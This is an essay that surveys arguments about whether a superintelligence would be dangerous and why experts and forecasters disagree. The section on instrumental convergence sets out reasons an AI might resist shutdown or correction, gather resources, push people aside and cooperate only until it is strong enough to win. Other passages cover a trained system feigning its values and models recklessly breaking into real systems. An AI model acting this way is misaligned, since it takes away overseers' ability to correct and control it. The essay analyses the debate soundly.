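The philosopher Peter Railton argues for optimism in a way that is compatible with the thesis. Psychopaths have some cognitive deficits, which suggests to him that learning to respond to moral considerations is connected to learning about the world in general. If so, a mind without morality would probably have other weaknesses, and engineers would rarely build a superintelligence that lacked it. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. He also points out that engineers can train an AI to pursue almost any score. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle around collecting points instead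 of playing the game as their designers intended. But these programs have narrow abilities, and Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to do nearly everything by pursuing an arbitrary score.

### Petersen's paperclip maker

The philosopher Steve Petersen gives the most detailed defence of moral insight among these works. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he tries to build it from ideas that Bostrom accepts. He starts with an AI whose makers told it to maximise paperclips. They can't have specified this goal completely. It may be unclear, for example, whether staples count, or a paperclip 20 nanometres long, or one that nobody could ever use because the paper and the people have all become paperclips. The AI has to work out the answers, so it must partly learn its own final goal.

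Learning a final goal sounds impossible, because the AI would need a standard for judging its answers, and that standard would be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, so the AI would adjust its beliefs and desires until they fit together. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

The argument then relies on the fact that software can be copied and rewritten. An AI that plans for the future has to pass its goal on to later versions of itself, and there may be no clear difference between a later version and a descendant. Petersen thinks the AI would then see that it is related to its makers in the same way as its later versions are related to it. It would work out that its makers wanted paperclips to hold paper together, and make useful ones. Since its makers' goals are connected to other people's, it would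 eventually try to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

A superintelligence that understands its makers' purposes may not adopt them, just as a son may know why his parents wanted him to be a doctor and still become a drummer. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He admits that his argument fails for a machine with a simple goal that its makers could specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a certain alloy, shape and size. He mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula, who seeks to cause as much suffering as possible.

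### Machines without animal drives

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting animal motives onto machines. In their view, humans want to dominate one another because this helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and engineers have no need to give a machine the same desire. Pinker agrees with Bostrom that being intelligent is different from wanting anything in particular, but he finds this reassuring.

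Bostrom agrees that an AI need not care about food, status or revenge. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines whose covers showed a giant insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why such a creature would find her attractive. Someone who imagines an AI with a lust for power may be making the same mistake of giving human desires to a nonhuman mind.

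The concerned don't need to assume any such lust. They rely instead on instrumental convergence, and the reasoning works for almost any final goal:

1. An AI has some final goal that it can affect in the future.
2. It can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.
3. It will work for the goal later only if it still has the goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing it.
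4. Energy, materials and money help with most goals, so it has a reason to acquire them.
5. People need the same resources and may want to correct the machine, so it has a reason to get them out of its way.

A machine could have these aims without enjoying power or fearing death. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people do it because not filing would interfere with everything else they want. Grace explains the conflict over resources with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle for red cubes, but they are rivals if there might not be enough energy for both projects.

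Each of these reasons can be outweighed. An AI should resist being switched off only if resisting gives it a better chance of reaching its goal than cooperating. A weak machine that people would catch and delete would therefore cooperate, but the same machine might resist once it was strong enough to win. The third step also has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its own goals to make itself trustworthy, if others could check that it had done so.

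So a machine without animal drives could still come into conflict with people, though not out of spite or vanity. A sceptic who shares Pinker's view has to explain why a machine built to do something useful would not have a goal of the kind described in the first step, or why such a goal would be harmless.

### Goals that do not demand everything

Grace gives several such explanations. The steps above apply most clearly to a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. No physical machine can be one, because the calculations would be too long. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal less consistently, including a human, a "pseudo-agent". A thermostat that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is a very weak pseudo-agent. A cleverer one might open and close the windows. A much more extreme one would pay for research, influence your culture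 and build a vast mining empire to maintain that temperature.

Customers presumably want a machine that stops well short of building the mining empire. If a machine that maximises a slightly wrong goal tends to cause disasters, one that pursues such a goal less forcefully should cause smaller problems, which its owners would notice and dislike. Grace therefore expects the market to favour machines that pursue goals only as far as is useful to the buyer. The market would do this only if the problems appear while the machine is still weak enough to correct, and if the harm falls on the people who choose it. Grace grants that buyers would probably choose machines that are more goal-directed than is good for everybody else.

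Some people expect AIs to turn themselves into maximisers, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes effort. Grace doubts that this would reliably happen. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices something wrong with its opinion of oranges and decides to like them exactly as much as pears, its preferences will still be circular.

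An AI with thoroughly consistent goals might also have values close enough to ours. People disagree about what matters, and would probably still disagree after long reflection. If an AI's values were no further from yours than a stranger's are, a future under its control might be no worse than one under the stranger's. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. If a description of what humans want left out boredom, the best future by that description might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people leave out whole items when they write a list from memory, whereas a machine that learns from many examples tends to make small errors. She can't think of one that would be catastrophic.

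Grace acknowledges that training could go wrong by accidentally producing a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its makers want. Its real values could then be almost anything. Her comparison with learned pictures of faces is less helpful here, because anyone can see whether a face has a nose, but nobody has been able to test a system's values in the situations where they matter most.

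Some goals also give little reason to gather resources. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time raising money for better chess lessons. Grace points out that people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build machines that do. Suppose an AI cares 5 per cent less about a result for each year it has to wait. A result a hundred years away then counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of what it would count for today. This discounting would rule out many long schemes, but not one that multiplied the AI's eventual results a thousandfold. It would also offer little protection if the AI could take control within a year.

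A goal can be limited in amount as well as in time. An AI whose goal was to make a hundred paperclips could stop after making them. But if its goal was to be as certain as possible that there were a hundred, it could always use another camera to check. Limiting the amount helps only if being fairly sure is enough to meet the goal.

### Whether smarter minds are more single-minded

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, doubts that a superintelligence would pursue any single goal consistently. In 2023 he proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He had asked a few scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by how well their behaviour fitted a single goal. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the rankings were opinions, and observers may find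 it harder to work out what a more intelligent entity is trying to do.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided each model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has only bias, and one that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has only variance. The researchers reasoned that a machine pursuing the wrong goal would make consistent errors, while a confused machine's errors would be scattered.

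They gave the models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The effect of size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

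In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their consistent errors (bias) shrank faster than their random errors (variance), so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a bad goal.

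The blogger RobertM (2026) disputed this conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error comes from variance, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. One of the “Hot Mess” paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers to a question look plausible, so the link between long reasoning and scattered errors might come from the questions rather than the models.

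The experiments are reasonable evidence that current models make scattered mistakes on long tasks, but weak evidence about the aims of a superintelligence, which might make few mistakes of any kind. Averaging several answers from a model also reduces the scatter. Hägele and colleagues found that it divided the variance by the number of answers, as theory predicts. An AI could do this while planning, though it couldn't average several attempts at an action that can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, consistent errors could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable.

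An agent can become less coherent and more powerful at the same time. A commenter on RobertM's post thinks Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is obviously more capable, and its internal disagreements would give a competitor little reassurance.

### Imitating people or searching for results

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, but he doesn't think intelligence itself is the cause. He thinks an AI could do something as difficult as building up a company over years only by searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome or by imitating skilled humans. A search can select any action that works, so a rule against lying easily becomes a rule against getting caught lying. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them.

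Byrnes thinks today's language models aren't ruthless by default because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people. He doubts that imitation could produce a superintelligence, because humanity invented science and industry without anyone to copy. A commenter suggested that a model which began by imitating humans might keep human-like goals as it went on learning. Byrnes thinks that enough learning from its own results would gradually replace what the model had learned from people. Another commenter proposed that cooperative agents might refuse to deal with ruthless ones. Byrnes answered that a clever ruthless AI would cooperate whenever it benefited from doing so, unless others could read its mind.

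He wrote this in February 2026, nine months before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could now cite mathematics as an example of machines going well beyond what people could show them, but searching for proofs doesn't require aims about people. Tasks in the outside world are more worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

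More capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this trend largely to companies' efforts to train their models to behave well. They add that capable models don't show the same agreement if they never had this training or if somebody has removed its effects. If they are right, the trend gives less support than it might seem to for the view that intelligence brings goodness.

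## When a disagreement may be explained by one side's error

People who argue at length about what a superintelligence could do or would want often start discussing each other instead of machines. Some give an explanation by error, which attributes the other side's view to a particular mistake. Harris does this when he says that people who feel safe aren't taking intelligence seriously, and Andreessen does the same to people who fear technology.

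People are tempted to explain a disagreement by the other side's error because well-informed opponents are unsettling. LeCun and Hinton shared a prize for work on the same technology, yet LeCun thinks the danger is negligible and Hinton thinks it is considerable. Anyone who agrees with one of them has to wonder what the other has noticed, unless the other is mistaken.

### Finding the mistake first

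The genetic fallacy is to judge whether a belief is true by looking only at where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though dreams are a poor source of chemistry.

In 1941, C. S. Lewis complained about a version of this fallacy that he called Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and heard his mother reply that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver decided that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and explain how they came to be so silly.

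Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. You may suspect wishful thinking, but to find out his balance you have to check his sums, not study his personality. If the sums are wrong, his wishes may explain why he got them wrong. Lewis therefore has no objection to explaining a mistake psychologically once somebody has found one.

C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to hold his view. He also noticed that anyone can do this. An AI researcher may be calm because his salary depends on building AI, and a safety researcher whose salary comes from donors who fear AI may be alarmed for that reason. Their salaries may explain their views, but they don't affect what a superintelligence would do.

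C. S. Lewis advised checking a man's calculation of his bank balance before attributing it to wishful thinking. This advice is harder to follow with the argument for concern about superior intelligence, because it has premises about machines that don't exist yet, which people can't check as they would a bank balance. But if the man's accounts were locked in a drawer and you knew his calculator was broken, you would be right to doubt his figure before finding any error in it.

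### Evidence of unreliable reasoning

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Its premises are that a certain process produced a belief and that the process would probably have produced the same belief even if the belief were false. If both are true, the believer needs some other reason to hold the belief. But the belief may still be true, because an unreliable process sometimes gives the right answer.

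The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines taking part in trials of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He feels as clear-headed as ever, but he has watched recordings of himself on the drug, heatedly defending obvious mistakes. Now he takes a pill that has a 50 per cent chance of being the drug, and solves a problem. Suppose he normally gets 95 per cent of such problems right, and 35 per cent on the drug. (These two figures are invented.) The chance that his answer is right is

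0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65.

He should be much less confident than usual, even if he can find nothing wrong with his working. Someone who solved the same problem without taking a pill would have no reason to worry.

Christensen has good reason to doubt himself because the recordings show what the drug does, and somebody knew the right answers to the earlier problems. People who think a salary or a love of science fiction has distorted their opponents' judgement need similar evidence from earlier cases in which the same influence led people to wrong conclusions and somebody later discovered the error.

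### What an opponent's opinion is worth

Disagreement can be evidence of a mistake. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends work out in their heads how much each owes for a restaurant meal. They have often done this before, and when they checked their disagreements with a calculator, each was right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Even philosophers who usually defend sticking to one's opinion tend to agree that the first friend should be hardly more confident in $43 than in $45.

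According to conciliatory views, many disputes are like this one, and people should often become much less confident when equally reliable people disagree with them. According to steadfast views, people may more often keep their confidence. Christensen traces the difference to a principle he calls Independence: when you decide how much somebody's opinion is worth, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your own answer. You may discount your friend's answer because she has drunk a bottle of wine, but not because you calculated $43.

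Without some rule like this, a person who knew little about a subject could dismiss any number of experts as wrong because they disagreed with him. Defenders of conciliatory views also consider what would happen over many disagreements. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races and never learn the official results. If you were 70 per cent confident in your judgement each time you disagreed, after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You would conclude that you were the better judge, although you had learned nothing about which of you was better.

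The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that conciliatory views ignore the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20 per cent. One person reads it correctly, while an equally reliable person misreads it and arrives at 80 per cent. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 per cent, as if they had reasoned equally well. Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response only to the disagreement, which is just one piece of evidence. The person who started at 80 per cent has responded correctly to the disagreement, but still has to correct the misreading.

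Many philosophers side with Kelly. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) acknowledges that the conciliatory view has had a largely negative reception. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's principle and defends a revised version that more often lets people keep their opinions. Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement, so anyone who holds the conciliatory view seems obliged to lose confidence in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga accepts that this problem refutes the fully conciliatory view. He recommends moving toward the other person's opinion on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

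The dispute about superintelligence differs from the one about the restaurant bill. Nothing like a calculator has ever settled an earlier dispute about superintelligence, so neither side has a record of being right. The two sides have often read different things, and many people on each side find the other's answer absurd. Finding an answer absurd can be a fair reason for keeping your own view. If your friend had said that each of you owed $430, several times the whole bill, you could safely assume that she had made a mistake, because you would both have agreed beforehand that such an answer was probably wrong. LeCun and Yampolskiy would not have agreed beforehand to treat a very high or very low estimate of the danger that way.

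So the debate among philosophers doesn't tell a worried person how far to move towards LeCun's view. But explaining a disagreement by one side's error requires only a modest form of Independence, which most people would accept in ordinary life. Someone who says that sceptics must be underestimating superintelligence, because otherwise they would be afraid, has assumed that fear is the right response, which is the question in dispute.

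Attributing someone's view to an error also changes the conversation with them. Marušić and White discuss whether people who disagree can still engage with each other as thinkers, and describe this as partly an ethical question. A sceptic who gives a reason, and is then told what error explains their view, may well feel that nobody has listened to the reason.

### Four conditions

A good explanation by error would meet four conditions:

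1. People can show that the mistake is a mistake without assuming an answer to the disputed question.
2. The mistake is commoner on one side than on the other.
3. People who stop making the mistake tend to change their view.
4. The mistake explains the disagreement better than rival explanations do.

Each side makes some mistakes that anyone can recognise without knowing whether superintelligence is dangerous. Some sceptics call a machine brilliant but assume it would fall for an obvious trick, and some worried people conclude that a machine will do something merely because it could.

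People who offer a diagnosis usually look for the mistake only among their opponents. Suppose that a researcher tests 50 sceptics and 50 concerned people, and gets these invented results:

| | Make the mistake | Do not make it |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 40 | 10 |
| Concerned | 30 | 20 |

Four out of five sceptics make the mistake, but so do most of the concerned people, so its frequency among sceptics doesn't show that it is why they are sceptics. Of the 70 people who make it, 40 (57 per cent) are sceptics, compared with 10 of the 30 who don't (33 per cent).

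Suppose the mistake causes this whole difference. If everyone corrected it, we would expect 33 per cent of those 70 people, or about 23 instead of 40, to be sceptics. The total number of sceptics would fall from 50 to about 33. The mistake would then account for only about a third of the scepticism, even though 80 per cent of sceptics make it.

The error might explain even less of the disagreement, because the scepticism may have come first. Someone who already thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to picture it carefully and will probably picture it badly. To find out which came first, researchers could correct the mistake in a randomly chosen group and see whether their views change. They should give everyone else an equally long and persuasive text on another subject, since people may shift their answers just to please whoever is asking.

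Correcting a person's mistake may leave their view unchanged because they have other reasons for it. In that case, the mistake was part of their thinking but did not explain the disagreement.

An error by one side has to explain the disagreement better than the ordinary alternatives. These include differences in evidence, values and social circle, and reasonable disagreement about just one of the four premises of the argument for concern.

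### What the concerned find wrong with sceptics

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares dismissing AI risk to denying climate change, and calls it AI risk denialism. But he uses "denial" mainly for people who reject concern even about existing systems. For future superintelligence he thinks "skepticism" is fairer, because the evidence is weaker and no such system exists to test. This concession greatly weakens the comparison, since climate scientists have measurements of what people deny.

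Yampolskiy suggests many causes of scepticism. Some sceptics haven't read the literature, and others have met only weak versions of the arguments. People are generally too optimistic about dangers to themselves, and the idea of a machine that surpasses them may threaten their self-respect. AI researchers also have careers and share options to protect. Yampolskiy points out that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. This case is a little like Christensen's recordings, because we now know that the companies were wrong. But he also mentions oil companies that denied the climate problem "despite knowing better", which means they were lying rather than mistaken.

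Yampolskiy also thinks that most AI researchers are the wrong experts to ask. Someone who knows all about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. He would rather listen to specialists in AI safety, but many people choose that specialty because they are already worried. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, while most philosophers don't. Counting only safety researchers' opinions comes close to assuming that there is a danger.

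Yampolskiy answers the sceptics' arguments, which he sorts into six categories, so he isn't just a Bulverist, someone who assumes his opponents are wrong and only explains how they came to be wrong. It's less clear that the mistakes he lists are more common among sceptics than among people who think a superior intelligence would be dangerous. He himself remarks that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels qualified to join the discussion, on either side.

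Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, tried to explain something slightly different. Many machine-learning researchers give a substantial probability to disaster when a survey asks them, but they don't behave as if they believed it. Bensinger suggests that four habits of mind are partly responsible:

- They make cautious-sounding predictions when they should be making cautious decisions.
- They wait for an unmistakable alarm before they act.
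- They expect future AI to resemble the systems they already know.
- They think of human extinction as something abstract, like an event in a story.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point about caution with a toll bridge. An accountant estimating the bridge's income might cautiously assume half the expected traffic, while an engineer designing it might cautiously assume ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. Using the accountant's figure to design the bridge would be a mistake even if the bridge never fell down. So Bensinger can show that it is a mistake to reuse a cautious estimate for a different purpose without assuming that AI is dangerous.

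Bensinger can't do the same for the expectation that future AI will resemble today's systems, because that is part of what people disagree about. A reader of his post suggested instead that many researchers give little weight to abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, and that the numbers they give in surveys don't express settled beliefs. This might be a different standard of evidence rather than an error. Bensinger presented his own account tentatively and asked readers for other ideas.

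### What sceptics find wrong with the concerned

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski published his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) on his site, Idle Words. In it, he asks the audience to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the door and say a UFO is on its way. If you take what he calls the inside view, you consider their arguments, and after an hour you may be unable to answer them. On the outside view, you notice their robes and remote compound and conclude that they belong to a cult.

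Cegłowski begins with the inside view, as Lewis would have wanted. He gives eleven arguments against the danger, so correcting a mistake in one would still leave the other ten. One is that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, couldn't have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier. Another is that an intelligent machine might not be ambitious, since Cegłowski's cleverest roommate did little except play *World of Warcraft* and smoke cannabis. In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Gray (2017) keeps his replies to these arguments separate from his comments on how people discuss the subject.

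Cegłowski then calls the believers' view a religion in which people build their own god, and he counts four ways it offers them immortality. He compares their fears to the shadows that children with torches cast on the inside of a tent. Nearly ten years later, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended this diagnosis. Yampolskiy cites Cegłowski's talk when he complains that people listen to web developers about AI safety.

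When a group in robes predicts that a UFO is coming, the robes are a fair reason for suspicion. People can notice them without deciding whether the UFO is coming, and past groups of this kind have been wrong. But the record of doomsday predictions would look much the same even if some predictions of extinction were well founded, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

Religious hope also doesn't explain well why some people are worried and others aren't. The promise of immortality appeals at least as much to people who look forward to superintelligence as to people who fear it. Cegłowski's own example of someone who expects never to die is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a famous optimist about AI.

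In The New Atlantis, Elkus makes the related charge that intellectuals overrate intellect. He thinks clever people who enjoy thought experiments tend to believe that cleverness gives them, or should give them, power over others. He sees a disguised hope in their fear of a machine that could rule the world by thinking, because such a machine would suffer few of the humiliations that hold nerds back. To support the charge, he notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health experts had enormous combined brainpower but still couldn't get the public to wear masks as they wanted.

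If intellectuals overrate intellect, however, we would expect sceptical intellectuals to do so too. Sceptics such as LeCun and Pinker have also made their careers by thinking. Elkus would need to show that worried intellectuals overrate intellect more than sceptical ones do.

His charge is the reverse of the underestimation claim, that sceptics expect too little of superior intelligence. Both could be true of different people. But to show that either group is mistaken, someone has to find out how much a superior intelligence could do. The two sides already disagree about that, so neither charge can settle their disagreement.

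A satirical post on the forum LessWrong mocks the fear of superintelligence. The writer pretends to argue that smart people are dangerous because they lie well, would naturally want to rule the rest of us, and can read, which makes them smarter still in a vicious cycle. The writer recalls that the Khmer Rouge targeted people who wore glasses, and proposes strict control of books and the internet. The post implies that people with this fear are anti-intellectual, whereas Elkus thinks they admire intellect too much. It's suspicious that critics can so easily find opposite motives behind the same belief, although people can both admire and resent the same thing.

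The joke doesn't reveal a mistake in the argument for concern, because a person can prefer facing a stupid burglar to facing a clever one without being against education.

Neither side has tested its explanations by correcting the alleged mistake and seeing whether people change their minds. Yampolskiy proposes ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers, but claims only that they may work.

### Intuitions about minds that nobody has met

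Many of these diagnoses amount to saying that the other side has bad intuitions. An intuition is evidence only if a person would be less likely to have it if it were false. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(intuition if true) / P(intuition if false).

Suppose a chess master feels uneasy in 80 per cent of positions where her king is in danger and in 10 per cent of positions where it is safe. Her unease multiplies the odds of danger by eight. She can rely on it because she has corrected it over thousands of games. Now suppose someone would have a 60 per cent chance of finding superintelligence frightening whether or not it was dangerous. Because the probability is the same in both cases, the fear does not change the odds of danger.

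Nobody has been able to learn about superintelligences through repeated practice and feedback, as a chess master learns chess. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, conclude that people can't prove or disprove such futures and can only judge how plausible they are. Idle Words similarly calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment.

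Some intuitions about superintelligence may come from experience with other things, though. Programmers have learned from thousands of bugs that software does what they wrote rather than what they meant. Historians know how powerful groups have often treated weak ones. Such experience is a good guide only to the extent that a superintelligence would resemble those programs or people. Bensinger applies this test to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo never hurt anybody, but this is reassuring only if future machines resemble it in the ways that matter. The same test applies to frightening comparisons with gorillas and conquistadors.

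An untrained intuition can still raise a question worth answering. Cegłowski begins his talk with the physicists who wondered, before the first test of an atomic bomb, whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the answer instead of relying on intuition, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety.

Nobody knows laws of that kind about minds. But people can test parts of the question on existing machines, for example by predicting whether a new system will deceive its monitors and then checking. Someone whose intuitions had often been right in such tests would have a track record, as the friends in the restaurant do. Other people would then have a reason to take those intuitions seriously, though a weaker one when the intuitions are about machines much more capable than those tested.

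## What studies of experts and forecasters found

If the underestimation claim is true of most sceptics, and they are calm because they expect too little of superior intelligence, researchers who study them should find the following:

- Sceptics doubt that machines far more capable than people will come.
- Sceptics have never met the arguments for concern, or misunderstand them.
- Sceptics who come to understand the arguments grow more worried.

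The claim that scepticism comes from underestimating superintelligence could still be true if one of these predictions failed. A sceptic might expect superintelligent machines to be built and know the arguments well, yet still picture a superintelligence as a harmless professor. But if all three predictions failed, supporters of the claim would need other evidence of underestimation.

### Eight weeks of argument

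In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on those dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

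Scott Alexander suspected that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and the journal Risk Analysis published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

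The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find exactly where they differ. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

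The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, making forecasts, arguing on a private forum and talking in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

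The study included only 22 people, whom the researchers picked because they disagreed, so it can't show how common any view is. Most of the sceptics were skilled forecasters, not AI developers, so the findings about them may not apply to sceptics who build AI, such as LeCun.

### Whether sceptics expect the machines

The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent.

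With figures this close, doubts about whether such AI will arrive can explain almost none of the disagreement. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI of this kind. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.12 per cent chance, the group's median at the end of the study, must then give it a chance of

0.12 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13 per cent

if the AI does arrive. The same calculation for the concerned gives 20 / 0.88, or about 23 per cent. Persuading the sceptic that the AI was certain to arrive would therefore raise the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent. (The medians for different questions may come from different people, so this is a rough guide.)

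An AI that does most work better than people is still less than a superintelligence, though, and the groups were far apart on what would come next. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic therefore expected people to stay in charge for another 350 years after machines could outthink them in nearly every line of work, which the sceptics expected by the end of this century.

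Some of the sceptics explained those 350 years by saying that AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require humans. Someone who believes the underestimation claim will find the figure suspicious. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the sceptics' long delay in its own summary of the study as a question that needs more research.

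AI researchers seem more willing to doubt that such machines will arrive soon. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27 per cent thought that existing methods could produce it. On a five-point scale of agreement with the quoted statement, academics averaged 3.2 and safety researchers averaged 1.9.

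Field emailed about 1,090 people and roughly one in ten replied, so his respondents may care more about the subject than most of their colleagues. The statement about how far off AGI is also mixes a forecast with a judgement about priorities, since a person might expect AGI in 40 years and still have more urgent worries. With those reservations, Field's results moderately support the prediction that sceptics doubt the machines will come. The prediction fails among the forecasters, unless it is about machines powerful enough to take charge.

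### Whether sceptics know the arguments

At the end of the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that people would probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when they tried to state the sceptics' case, but did not separately list the sceptics' doubt that AI would want to harm large numbers of people.

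The sceptics stated the concerned side's case about as well as the concerned side had stated theirs. They wrote that nobody knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, that progress has been faster than expected, and that competition will make developers careless. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. One sceptic's account of the concerned side's case included a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

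A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that human survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Choosing one argument over the other can determine the estimate before anyone looks at the evidence. If extinction requires six separate failures, each with a 50 per cent chance, the chance of extinction is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If survival requires six separate successes with the same odds, the chance of survival is about 1.6 per cent, which puts the chance of extinction at about 98.4 per cent. Someone who knows only one of these arguments will find the other side's estimate absurd.

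Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them. A person can also state an argument correctly without having pictured what it describes. Even so, the sceptics had heard the case for concern, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain their views.

Field's respondents knew much less about it. Sixty-three per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The abstract of his paper mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. That is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. The paper's table shows that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it.

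Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and the catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters overlap a good deal. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

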